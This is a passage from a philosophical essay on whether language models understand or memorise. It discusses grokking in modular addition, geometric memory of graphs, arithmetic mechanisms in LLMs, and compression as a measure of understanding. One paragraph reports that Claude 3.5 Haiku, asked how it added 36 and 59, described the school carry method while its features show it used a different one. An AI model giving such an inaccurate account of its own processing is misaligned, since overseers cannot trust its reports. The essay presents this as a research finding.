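A sceptic can accept every successful intervention and still deny that any of these models understands anything. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. A jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, forms in the simulation even though nobody programmed it in, much as the board appeared in Othello-GPT. A scientist can locate the jet stream in the model's numbers and move it by altering the temperatures, which changes the paths of the simulated storms. The climate model contains the right structure and relies on it, yet nobody thinks it understands jet streams.

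How a system came to encode its relations doesn't seem to affect what it understands now. Physicists gave the climate model its equations, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn the board, but if someone had written Othello-GPT's weights by hand, it would predict the same moves in the same way.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that using an internal structure is enough for understanding. Williams requires that a correspondence help explain why a system succeeds at its task, and a climate model arguably meets this condition too, because its forecasts would be worse if its winds matched the real ones less closely. Its numbers may well represent the wind. The jet stream would then be a case of representation without understanding, which most accounts allow. This is consistent with the relational claim, which is only that relational structure is necessary for understanding.

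A climate model lacks most of the conceptual role of "jet stream". It only calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. A meteorologist who understands jet streams can also infer strong winds from a surprisingly quick flight from New York to London, recognise a jet stream on an unfamiliar map, and explain why airlines plan their routes around it. If she uses a climate model to help with any of this, she has to connect its calculations to the flight, the map or the routes herself.

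Othello-GPT is closer to the climate model than to the meteorologist. It uses its board to predict legal moves, and there is no evidence that it could use the same board to identify who is winning. The sceptic's comparison is therefore fair for Othello-GPT, but less so for Sonnet 4.5, in which one representation of a country can affect answers about its capital, language and continent, depending on the question. The two models differ in how many uses a representation has and whether the model can select among them, though the failed swaps show that even Sonnet 4.5 did this only some of the time.

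The sceptic may reply that a model that used these relations in every way the meteorologist does would still understand nothing. Her objection then no longer depends on jet streams or on relations, and she must say what else is missing. If her answer is conscious experience, these interventions cannot settle the matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside discussion of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, concludes that they do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

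## Training experiments in which stored cases give way to general structure

Interventions on a finished model can show which relations it uses, but not whether it once relied on stored cases. To find that out, researchers save copies of a model throughout training and examine them. In the best-studied example, a small transformer learned a kind of addition. For thousands of rounds it could answer only the questions it was trained on, and then it began to answer the others too.

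Beckmann and Queloz say that a researcher discovered this pattern after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 and called it *grokking*, Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding. It is also called delayed generalisation.

### A clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, we subtract 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13.

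This task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 55 comes after 54. The network had over 200,000 weights, plenty to store the answers to its training questions.

The network soon answered nearly 100% of the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Anyone who tested the network after 5,000 passes could reasonably have concluded that it was just a lookup table.

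### How the network adds 55 and 71

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method from its weights and activations. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, then 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees. Removing one full turn, which is equivalent to subtracting 113, leaves 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

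The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them in a way that matches two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 55 and 71, the first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. The second gives 0.662, which is the sine of the same angle.

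The network then scores every possible answer. An answer with angle γ scores cos(α + β − γ), which is exactly 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. On this circle, however, 12 and 14 would each score 0.998, too close to 1 for the network to separate them easily from 13.

The network solves this problem by adding up the scores from several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn from the next. The main network used five frequencies. The table shows the scores that four possible answers to 55 + 71 would receive if all five circles counted equally.

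| Frequency | 13 | 14 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The first circle hardly distinguishes 13 from 21 or 29, but only 13 scores 1 on every circle.

This method still includes a lookup, because the network's first layer is a table of sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers. The table is small because many sums share its entries, as with the table of digits in Levesque's Book B.

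### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used these sines and cosines by removing parts of its computation and measuring the effect on its loss, or prediction error.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the predictions slightly worse. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the MLP layer with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change.

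They trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same method, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. When the researchers removed those frequencies, each network did worse than chance.

### Gradual growth beneath an abrupt change

Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. First, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training questions. This should barely affect a network that had only memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. Second, they kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network did.

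| Phase | Passes | Training questions | Test questions | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays low | The answers depend more and more on the five frequencies |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises sharply | The memorised answers disappear |

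The general method grew steadily during the second phase and was largely in place by the end of it, but the network's answers showed no progress. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a 2023 paper that builds on this work, describes the memorised answers as noise that drowned out the general method on new questions. Test accuracy rose when the memorised answers disappeared.

The network's abrupt improvement therefore came from a gradual change in how it produced its answers. For thousands of passes, its weights contained both stored answers and a partly working method for calculating them. However, the researchers could make these measurements only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when its test accuracy would rise.

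### Why the stored answers disappear

A network that has memorised the answers to all its training questions can still go on to learn a general method. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. A weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. Both methods answer the training questions correctly, but the general method does so with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the general method, and later removes the memorised answers because they are no longer necessary.

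If this is right, the balance should depend on the number of training questions, because a store of answers grows with that number while the general method stays the same size. The researchers tested this by varying the share of the 12,769 questions they used for training.

| Share used in training | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | The network memorised the answers and had not generalised after 40,000 passes |
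| 30% to 50% | The network memorised first and generalised later |
| 60% or more | The network generalised without a delay |

A similar effect appeared with addition modulo 53, which has only 2,809 questions and is therefore easier to memorise. Networks generalised on it only when the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. Without weight decay, the network for addition modulo 113 never generalised. Randomly switching off units during training could replace weight decay, so generalising seems to require some pressure against storing answers one by one.

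*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other circuits matter much for this task. Beckmann and Queloz add that delayed generalisation usually comes with a fall in the network's description length, roughly the number of bits needed to specify what it has learned.

### Other networks and other sums

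Some networks learn modular addition differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that changing the training settings could lead to quite different mechanisms. But the trigonometric method also appears outside transformers that process text. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found delayed generalisation and the same formulas in a network that received pictures of two numbers and produced a picture of their sum.

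Multiplication at first seemed to need a messier method, because researchers who looked for a few important frequencies found that the network used all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Multiplying two powers of the same number means adding their exponents, and a network can exploit this. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 include every number from 1 to 6:

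| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number with exponent 5 is 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, we can see that the network again uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding angles. Researchers made a similar mistake with Othello-GPT when they looked for black and white discs and missed "mine" and "yours". When researchers fail to find general structure in a network, they may only have looked for it in the wrong form.

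### Remembering facts that follow no rule

A network can replace stored sums with a method because the sums follow a rule, but many facts can't be worked out this way. For example, no other fact about France tells you that its capital is Paris. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that networks often arrange even these facts into a larger structure, rather than keeping them in something like a lookup table.

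The researchers used a graph that resembles a railway map, with up to 10,000 separate lines leading out from a central station. They trained a transformer on every pair of neighbouring stations, in both directions. For 75% of the lines, they also trained it to list the stations from the centre to the end of the line when given the last station. They then tested it on the other lines, where it had seen every link but never the whole route.

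The hard part is naming the first station after the centre, because there may be 10,000 to choose from. After that, each station leads to only one new neighbour. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers therefore trained the network to name only the first station and gave it no help with the rest of the route. On maps with as many as 50,000 stations, the network named the right first station for up to 100% of the unseen lines, compared with about one in 10,000 for random guessing.

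A table of neighbours makes this task very hard to learn. The network would have to look up the last station's neighbour, then that station's neighbour, and so on for up to ten steps before producing any output. Training would reward it only if the final result was right, so a network that had learned nine of the ten steps might do no better than one that had learned none. The network failed at the task when Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the stations' vectors at arbitrary values, which forced it to rely on such a table.

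### Two ways to store the same map

The researchers call the table of neighbours *associative memory*. Each station u has a vector Φ(u), which serves only as an arbitrary label, and a matrix W records which stations are neighbours. The network scores a pair of stations u and v as

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

which is high only if the two stations appeared together in training. In *geometric memory*, the information is in the vectors themselves, and in the simplest case the score is

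score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Suppose a map has two lines, A and B, with three stations each, numbered outwards from the centre. A geometric memory might give A1, A2 and A3 the vectors (5, 2), (6, 1) and (5, 0), and B1, B2 and B3 the vectors (2, 5), (1, 6) and (0, 5). The table compares A3 with some of the other stations.

| Station | Steps from A3 | Seen with A3 in training | Associative score | Geometric score |
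|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 30 |
| A1 | 2 | No | 0 | 25 |
| B1 | 4 | No | 0 | 10 |
| B3 | 6 | No | 0 | 0 |

To find the first station on the way to A3, the network must choose between A1 and B1. The associative scores don't help, because both are 0. The geometric scores are 25 for A1 and 10 for B1, even though neither station ever appeared with A3. The network can therefore choose A1 with a single comparison, although the task seemed to require a chain of lookups.

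Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained networks, where the vector for the last station on a line was closer to the vector for the first station on that line than to those for the first stations on other lines. They found the same pattern in Mamba, a design that does not use attention. On a harder map, where the lines kept branching, the transformer still did better than chance.

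This result matters for the relational claim because the network learned relations that no single training example contained. A dictionary reader has to follow chains of definitions, but training had already turned each chain of stations into a distance that the network could use directly. However, like cosine similarity, this kind of score is the same whichever item comes first, so it cannot record inclusion by itself.

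The researchers also had to supply each link in both directions for the large maps. When they supplied links in only one direction, the network could not find the routes, which resembles the reversal curse. However, the same sort of network could not solve even tiny maps when each prompt contained a new map. This differs from the models that could reverse a sentence in the prompt but not a stored fact.

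### Why the geometry is a puzzle

The explanation for modular addition does not work here. A rule for adding is much more compact than thousands of stored sums, but no link on a railway map of this kind follows from the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four reasons why a network might still develop a geometry.

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training on whole routes requires it | It also appeared when the network learned only pairs of neighbours |
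| The network has no room for a table | The same designs could store a table when the researchers fixed the vectors |
| A table is harder to find in training | On tiny maps, a table took 2 steps of training and a geometry took 100 or more |
| A table takes up much more space | On maps like these, it takes the same space or at most twice as much |

The researchers say the geometry arises even when it is "more complex" than the lookup table. This added complexity is clearest in the time training takes to find the geometry, since they do not show that it takes up more space. It is unclear why training continues past a table that is quick to find, fits the data perfectly and is about as compact.

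They offer part of an answer. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring stations and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying A by itself counts the two-step routes between stations, and multiplying ten copies of A counts the ten-step routes. We can break A down into patterns of different strengths, called eigenvectors, and repeated multiplication makes the strongest patterns dominate. If one pattern is twice as strong as another in A, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as strong in the product of ten copies. A network that keeps mainly the strongest patterns in A therefore also keeps information about distant stations.

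Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that in networks too simple to hold an ordinary table of neighbours, training kept mainly these patterns, even without weight decay or a shortage of space. They do not know why deeper networks, which could use a table, so often develop a geometry as well. But one of their small networks, given different starting weights and a low learning rate, stored a map purely as a table. They suspect that transformers usually contain a mixture of table and geometry, and say it is unclear how to separate them in a network with many layers.

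Geometric memory may also have drawbacks. It is less exact than a table, so a network might wrongly link two things whose vectors are merely close together. It could also make facts harder to edit, because moving one vector changes its relation to all the others.

### From small networks to large language models

These networks learned closed tasks, in which every question had one correct answer and the researchers knew the rule or map in advance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is far from clear that their results extend to natural language, where studies have found mixed results on whether models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one layer.

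Large language models may not go through the same phases either, since they meet much of their training text only a few times. Nanda and colleagues trained another small transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new random examples at every step. Sums almost never repeated, so there was no period in which the model could answer only its training questions. It still improved in bursts, as it learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. When they trained it on only 700 examples, the delay returned.

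In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. They argued that the models added by rotating these representations, much as Nanda's network did.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described a less tidy mechanism in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found many units that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and made answers that fitted it more likely. No single unit could do the sum, but together the units usually produced the right answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels, since a unit that responds to every answer ending in 5 also responds to one position on a circle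 of ten.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was around 92. Another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model's stored description of addition was correct, but it had used a different method to add.

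The model has probably stored the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5, which it can use for every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This method differs from both a table of complete sums and the school procedure. Freeborn uses the term *fractured understanding* for a network that relies on many fragments, each reliable within its own range, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. He is writing about neural networks in general, but the description suits these models' arithmetic well. Such a model can answer sums it has never seen and still fail on longer numbers, for which some of the fragments no longer work.

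## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using a method somewhere between a table of sums and a general rule. Addition modulo 113 is a good example for showing how many methods lie between the two, because we can count exactly what a program has to store.

### From a table to a rule

A program with no rules for addition must store all 12,769 answers. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A programmer can shorten the table by replacing entries with relations.

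The order of the two numbers makes no difference, so the program can look up 55 + 71 when someone asks for 71 + 55. It then needs only 6,441 answers. Next, suppose the table has a row for each first number. The row for 0 is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 112. The row for 1 is the same list moved one place to the left, with the 0 at the end. The program can therefore store only the row for 0 and shift it to get the others. To find 55 + 71, it shifts the row 55 places and reads the number in column 71, which is 13. Finally, the row for 0 is a list of numbers in order, so the program can drop it too. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

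| What the program uses | Answers stored | Bits for the answers | Answers that go wrong if one stored number is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full table | 12,769 | 87,000 | 1 |
| Half the table and a rule about order | 6,441 | 44,000 | 1 or 2 |
| One row and a rule about shifting | 113 | 770 | 113 |
| The general rule | None | None | 6,441, if the rule has 112 in place of 113 |

The last column is a rough measure of relational structure, because it shows how many answers share one stored number.

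The rules also take up space. A 30-character line of code takes about 240 bits, so a rule of that length starts to save space once it has replaced 36 entries. The programmer could delete the entries one at a time, which would put thousands of intermediate programs between the first row and the second, with no gap in the series.

### Compression as a measure of understanding

Freeborn uses description length to define memorisation. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed for whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

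L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Even a bad rule can meet this condition. Suppose a program adds the two numbers but never subtracts 113. It is right for 6,441 questions and wrong for the other 6,328. To correct it, the programmer must store one bit per question to mark whether the rule's answer is right, plus the correct answer wherever it is wrong. These corrections take about 56,000 bits, roughly a third less than the full table. The correct rule needs no corrections, so it saves almost all of the table's storage.

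For Freeborn, memorisation is the limit at which there is no compression, as in the full table. At the other extreme, a compact model gives reliable predictions over a wide range of conditions. He places most real systems between these extremes and concludes that understanding comes in degrees.

He illustrates the degrees with astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force, and Carl Friedrich Gauss derived the form of that law from a field spreading evenly in three dimensions. Each of the later three explained something his predecessor had to take as given.

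Freeborn also trained two systems on some of Brahe's observations. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky at each date. It estimated positions between the observations fairly well but contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. The other could fit only ellipses. It found an orbital period of 687 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But the restriction to ellipses built in part of Kepler's insight, as Freeborn acknowledges, so it is debatable how much of the result came from learning.

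### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

Suppose a network learns addition modulo 113 only from questions with small numbers, whose sums never reach 113. The shortest rule that fits all the training data is to add the numbers without subtracting 113. This rule is shorter than the correct one, but it fails on almost half of all possible questions.

Real networks make this kind of mistake. Freeborn cites an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using even numbers as the training data. It worked for other nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. In binary notation every even number ends in 0, so a network can fit such data by copying the other digits and always writing 0 at the end. Image classifiers also learn to rely on the background of a photograph when it happens to correlate with the right label.

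Freeborn argues that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The system must also be robust, meaning its predictions stay roughly the same when someone changes features that should not matter, such as the lighting in a photograph. He regards compression and robustness as two ways of measuring the same thing, since a system that stored every detail of its training data would tend to fail when those details changed.

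That is true of most tasks, but the programs for addition modulo 113 show that the two measures can give opposite results. The full table passes any robustness test within its task because all its answers are right, but it has no compression. The rule that never subtracts is highly compressed but fails on larger numbers. Freeborn also concedes that which features "should not matter" depends on our interests. A single scale from memorising to understanding therefore looks too simple.

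Compression is also an imperfect measure of relational structure. The networks that learned a railway map as a geometry saved little or no space compared with a table of neighbouring stations, but they could find the way to distant stations with a single comparison.

Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding adds another measure, how far the parts of a system support one another. He takes this measure from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part is no evidence for the rest. The full table is monstrous, since checking the entry for 55 + 71 gives no evidence about any other entry. Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic is much less monstrous, because its stored fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5 applies to one in 50 random sums, although it does not help with the other 49.

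Freeborn expects fragments like these to be common because networks usually learn them before a general rule, and once the fragments make the error small enough, further training does little to replace them. He thinks a network needs two things to learn a general rule: a task with a simple rule, and some further push towards simplicity, such as weight decay.

### Arguments for a difference of kind

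The series of programs rules out a gap, but programs at opposite ends of it could still differ in kind. A five-year-old is a child and not an adult, even though children become adults gradually.

The steps are also not all gradual. A programmer can delete entries one by one, but the rule that order makes no difference is either in the program or not. A defender of the complex-program reply can answer that even this division is less sharp in trained networks, since the general method for addition modulo 113 grew stronger over thousands of training passes while the stored answers were still there.

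Block would object to measuring the difference by amount at all. He holds that intelligence depends on the kind of processing that produces an answer, so his table of conversations would be no more intelligent if it covered two hours instead of one. The series supports him on this point, because adding entries to a table never brings it closer to the rule. Later programs in the series store less than the earlier ones but have more structure, because a relation has replaced stored answers. Someone who says that a dictionary and a complex program differ "only in amount" must therefore mean the amount of structure, and a larger dictionary may have hardly more structure in proportion to its size.

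A rule can also cover cases that no finite table holds. This advantage isn't visible in addition modulo 113, because its table is complete. To switch to addition modulo 127, the programmer only has to change one number in the rule to get all 16,129 answers right, but she has to add 3,360 entries to the table and correct another 6,328. Ordinary addition has no largest number, so every table leaves out infinitely many sums that the rule covers, which looks more like a difference in kind than a threshold on a scale of degree.

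Rules differ in kind from tables, even though a machine that follows a rule for addition also gives only finitely many answers. It runs out of memory, just as a person runs out of paper or patience. With more memory, the machine could continue using the same instructions, whereas somebody would have to work out new answers to extend a table. This difference doesn't show that following a rule is understanding. A pocket calculator follows rules for addition, and few people think it understands numbers.

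### Degrees with a threshold

Some philosophers hold that understanding comes in degrees but that a person counts as understanding only above some threshold. In Christoph Kelp's 2015 account, the best possible understanding of a subject is complete knowledge of it that is as well connected as it could be. People understand the subject better or worse depending on how close they come to this ideal. A person counts as understanding it, without qualification, if she comes close enough to do the tasks that matter in the context, given the necessary skills and reasonable conditions.

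Kelp's account fits the relational claim well, because his ideal requires connections as well as information. It also lets the threshold for understanding vary with context. A wedding guest understands "bachelor" well enough if she can work out that a bachelor has come without a wife. In a discussion of canon law, the same knowledge may not be enough, because she has no idea whether the word applies to priests. Unlike the freezing point of water, this threshold depends partly on what we want from her.

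Other thresholds depend more on the system. Regardless of what someone is asking for, the program that never subtracts cannot answer any question whose sum is 113 or more, and adding one instruction lets it answer them all.

People who think understanding comes in degrees may still deny that every system has some. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi distinguish a camp that sees a sharp divide between real and simulated understanding from one that sees a continuum from complicated symbol-handling to simple meaning. They place the linguist Christopher Manning in the second camp. He holds that understanding consists in a rich network of meaningful connections, and that language models have it incompletely. The paper largely sides with this camp but agrees with Searle that his Chinese Room understands nothing, on the grounds that its rulebook is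 too primitive to model the structure of meaning.

Their reason does not fit Searle's example. His room contains a script about restaurants and gives answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, which a primitive rulebook could not do. They would do better to say that a primitive rulebook would not understand, and that Searle's would need to be far more sophisticated than he suggests.

In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) distinguishes four forms of understanding: linking words to things, drawing inferences, grasping intentions and knowing something through bodily experience. He wonders whether several of these are only degrees of structural complexity, since they seem to emerge together when a model masters language. Bodily experience, he suggests, may differ in kind. If it does, adding structure will not give a system that form of understanding.

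### Conscious experience as a requirement

Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose both think that understanding requires consciousness. As Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote him, Penrose argues that we normally use "understanding" for something that involves awareness. This is weak support, because until recently everything that people said could understand was also conscious, so their usage could not show whether consciousness was required.

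Chen and colleagues make a better case with examples. They cite the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can define the word and use it in a sentence but, according to her mother, lacks the experience that goes with it. They also describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two as a bowling ball and a peppercorn. She seems to understand the difference in size better, or perhaps in another way, although the number has not changed.

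Neither example settles the matter. Chen and colleagues point out that experience may be needed only to produce the understanding. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate model of love without having been in love, but the model constitutes the understanding and could remain after the feeling has gone. The bowling ball may help because it lets the woman make comparisons she could not make with a seven-digit number. People often feel they understand something when they do not, so the feeling of understanding, at least, is a poor guide to whether they do.

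Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that meaning does not depend on anyone's experience of it. When Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical idea of a group, it had properties that he never thought of and that later mathematicians discovered. This is a good reason to believe that a structure can exist without anyone being aware of it. It is a much weaker reason to believe that a system without awareness can understand the structure, since Galois did not understand those properties himself.

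Part of the dispute may be verbal. Defays reports that David Chalmers distinguishes between being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. A system without consciousness lacks the third by definition but might have the first two. The remaining disagreement is whether understanding a given concept requires the third. This is plausible for "pain" and perhaps for "love", but it is hard to see what experience someone would need to understand "bachelor" or addition modulo 113, beyond whatever helped her learn them.

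### The right history as a requirement

More structure also cannot supply a system's past. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex through conversation. It has never met Alex B., a patient so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many people would say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B.

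The example is persuasive about whom the therapist understands, but not about how much, because the therapist could help Alex B. just as well if she came for an appointment tomorrow. A requirement about history may therefore belong with grounding, as part of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

History might matter more than this if it explains how a representation can be mistaken. On one view, an internal state has the function of representing bridges if evolution or learning selected it for doing so, and it misrepresents when it responds to something else. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is such a selection process. When researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature until Claude claimed to be the bridge, the feature was active when it should not have been, but we can call that an error only if something determines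 when the feature should be active.

Freeborn also mentions accounts of content that don't depend on a history of selection. On one of them, a state is about a condition if it reliably varies with that condition and the system can use that relationship. An exact copy of a trained model could meet this standard whatever its origin, so the account avoids Søgaard's objection to making content depend on training history.

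Neither requirement separates tables from rules. Chen and colleagues note that LOOK-UP's entries may come from measurements of real falling objects, which would give it a direct link to its subject. EQUATION's programmer might have copied the formula from a textbook. Consciousness does not distinguish the two either, since presumably neither system is conscious. A philosopher who relies on these requirements is describing a difference between people and machines, or between some machines and others, that is independent of the difference between a stored definition and relational structure.

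Systems that meet both requirements can also differ in how fully they meet them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system trained on pictures and descriptions of strawberries may understand them better than one trained on descriptions alone, because it has more connections to actual strawberries. Someone who has tasted a strawberry may understand them better still.

### Three tiers in one model

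Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding in language models into three tiers, each of which depends on a different level of internal organisation.

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge in text, in several languages and in pictures |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, including facts that change | Michael Jordan is a basketball player; a disc in Othello has changed colour |
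| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts | Addition modulo 113 |

The tiers form a hierarchy, but the steps between them are not alike. The link from "cat" to "mammal" belongs to the first tier because it is part of the concept, and the link from the bridge to San Francisco belongs to the second because the bridge could have been elsewhere. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, an MLP layer stores both links in the same way, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of link can be sharply distinguished. A conceptual link in the first tier and a fixed fact in the second may therefore differ only in what they are about, not in how the model works. The third tier does require a new mechanism, and it corresponds to the end of the series from table to rule.

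A model may reach the third tier on one task but not on another. Because one model can mix higher mechanisms with cruder ones, Beckmann and Queloz want to ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than where language models stand in the hierarchy. Even a single task may involve several mechanisms, as with Othello-GPT's predictions late in the game.

Facts that follow no rule, such as the capitals of the world, have no third tier to reach. A person who has memorised that Paris is the capital of France has not missed a principle. Her understanding of the fact consists in its links to other facts, such as where the French government sits. It would be unfair to fault a model for storing the fact when we do not fault her for memorising it.

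Where a rule exists, a model may have all of it, part of it or a collection of substitutes. If a model has only substitutes for the rule of addition, whether it understands addition could therefore have a different answer for two-digit sums than for twenty-digit sums.
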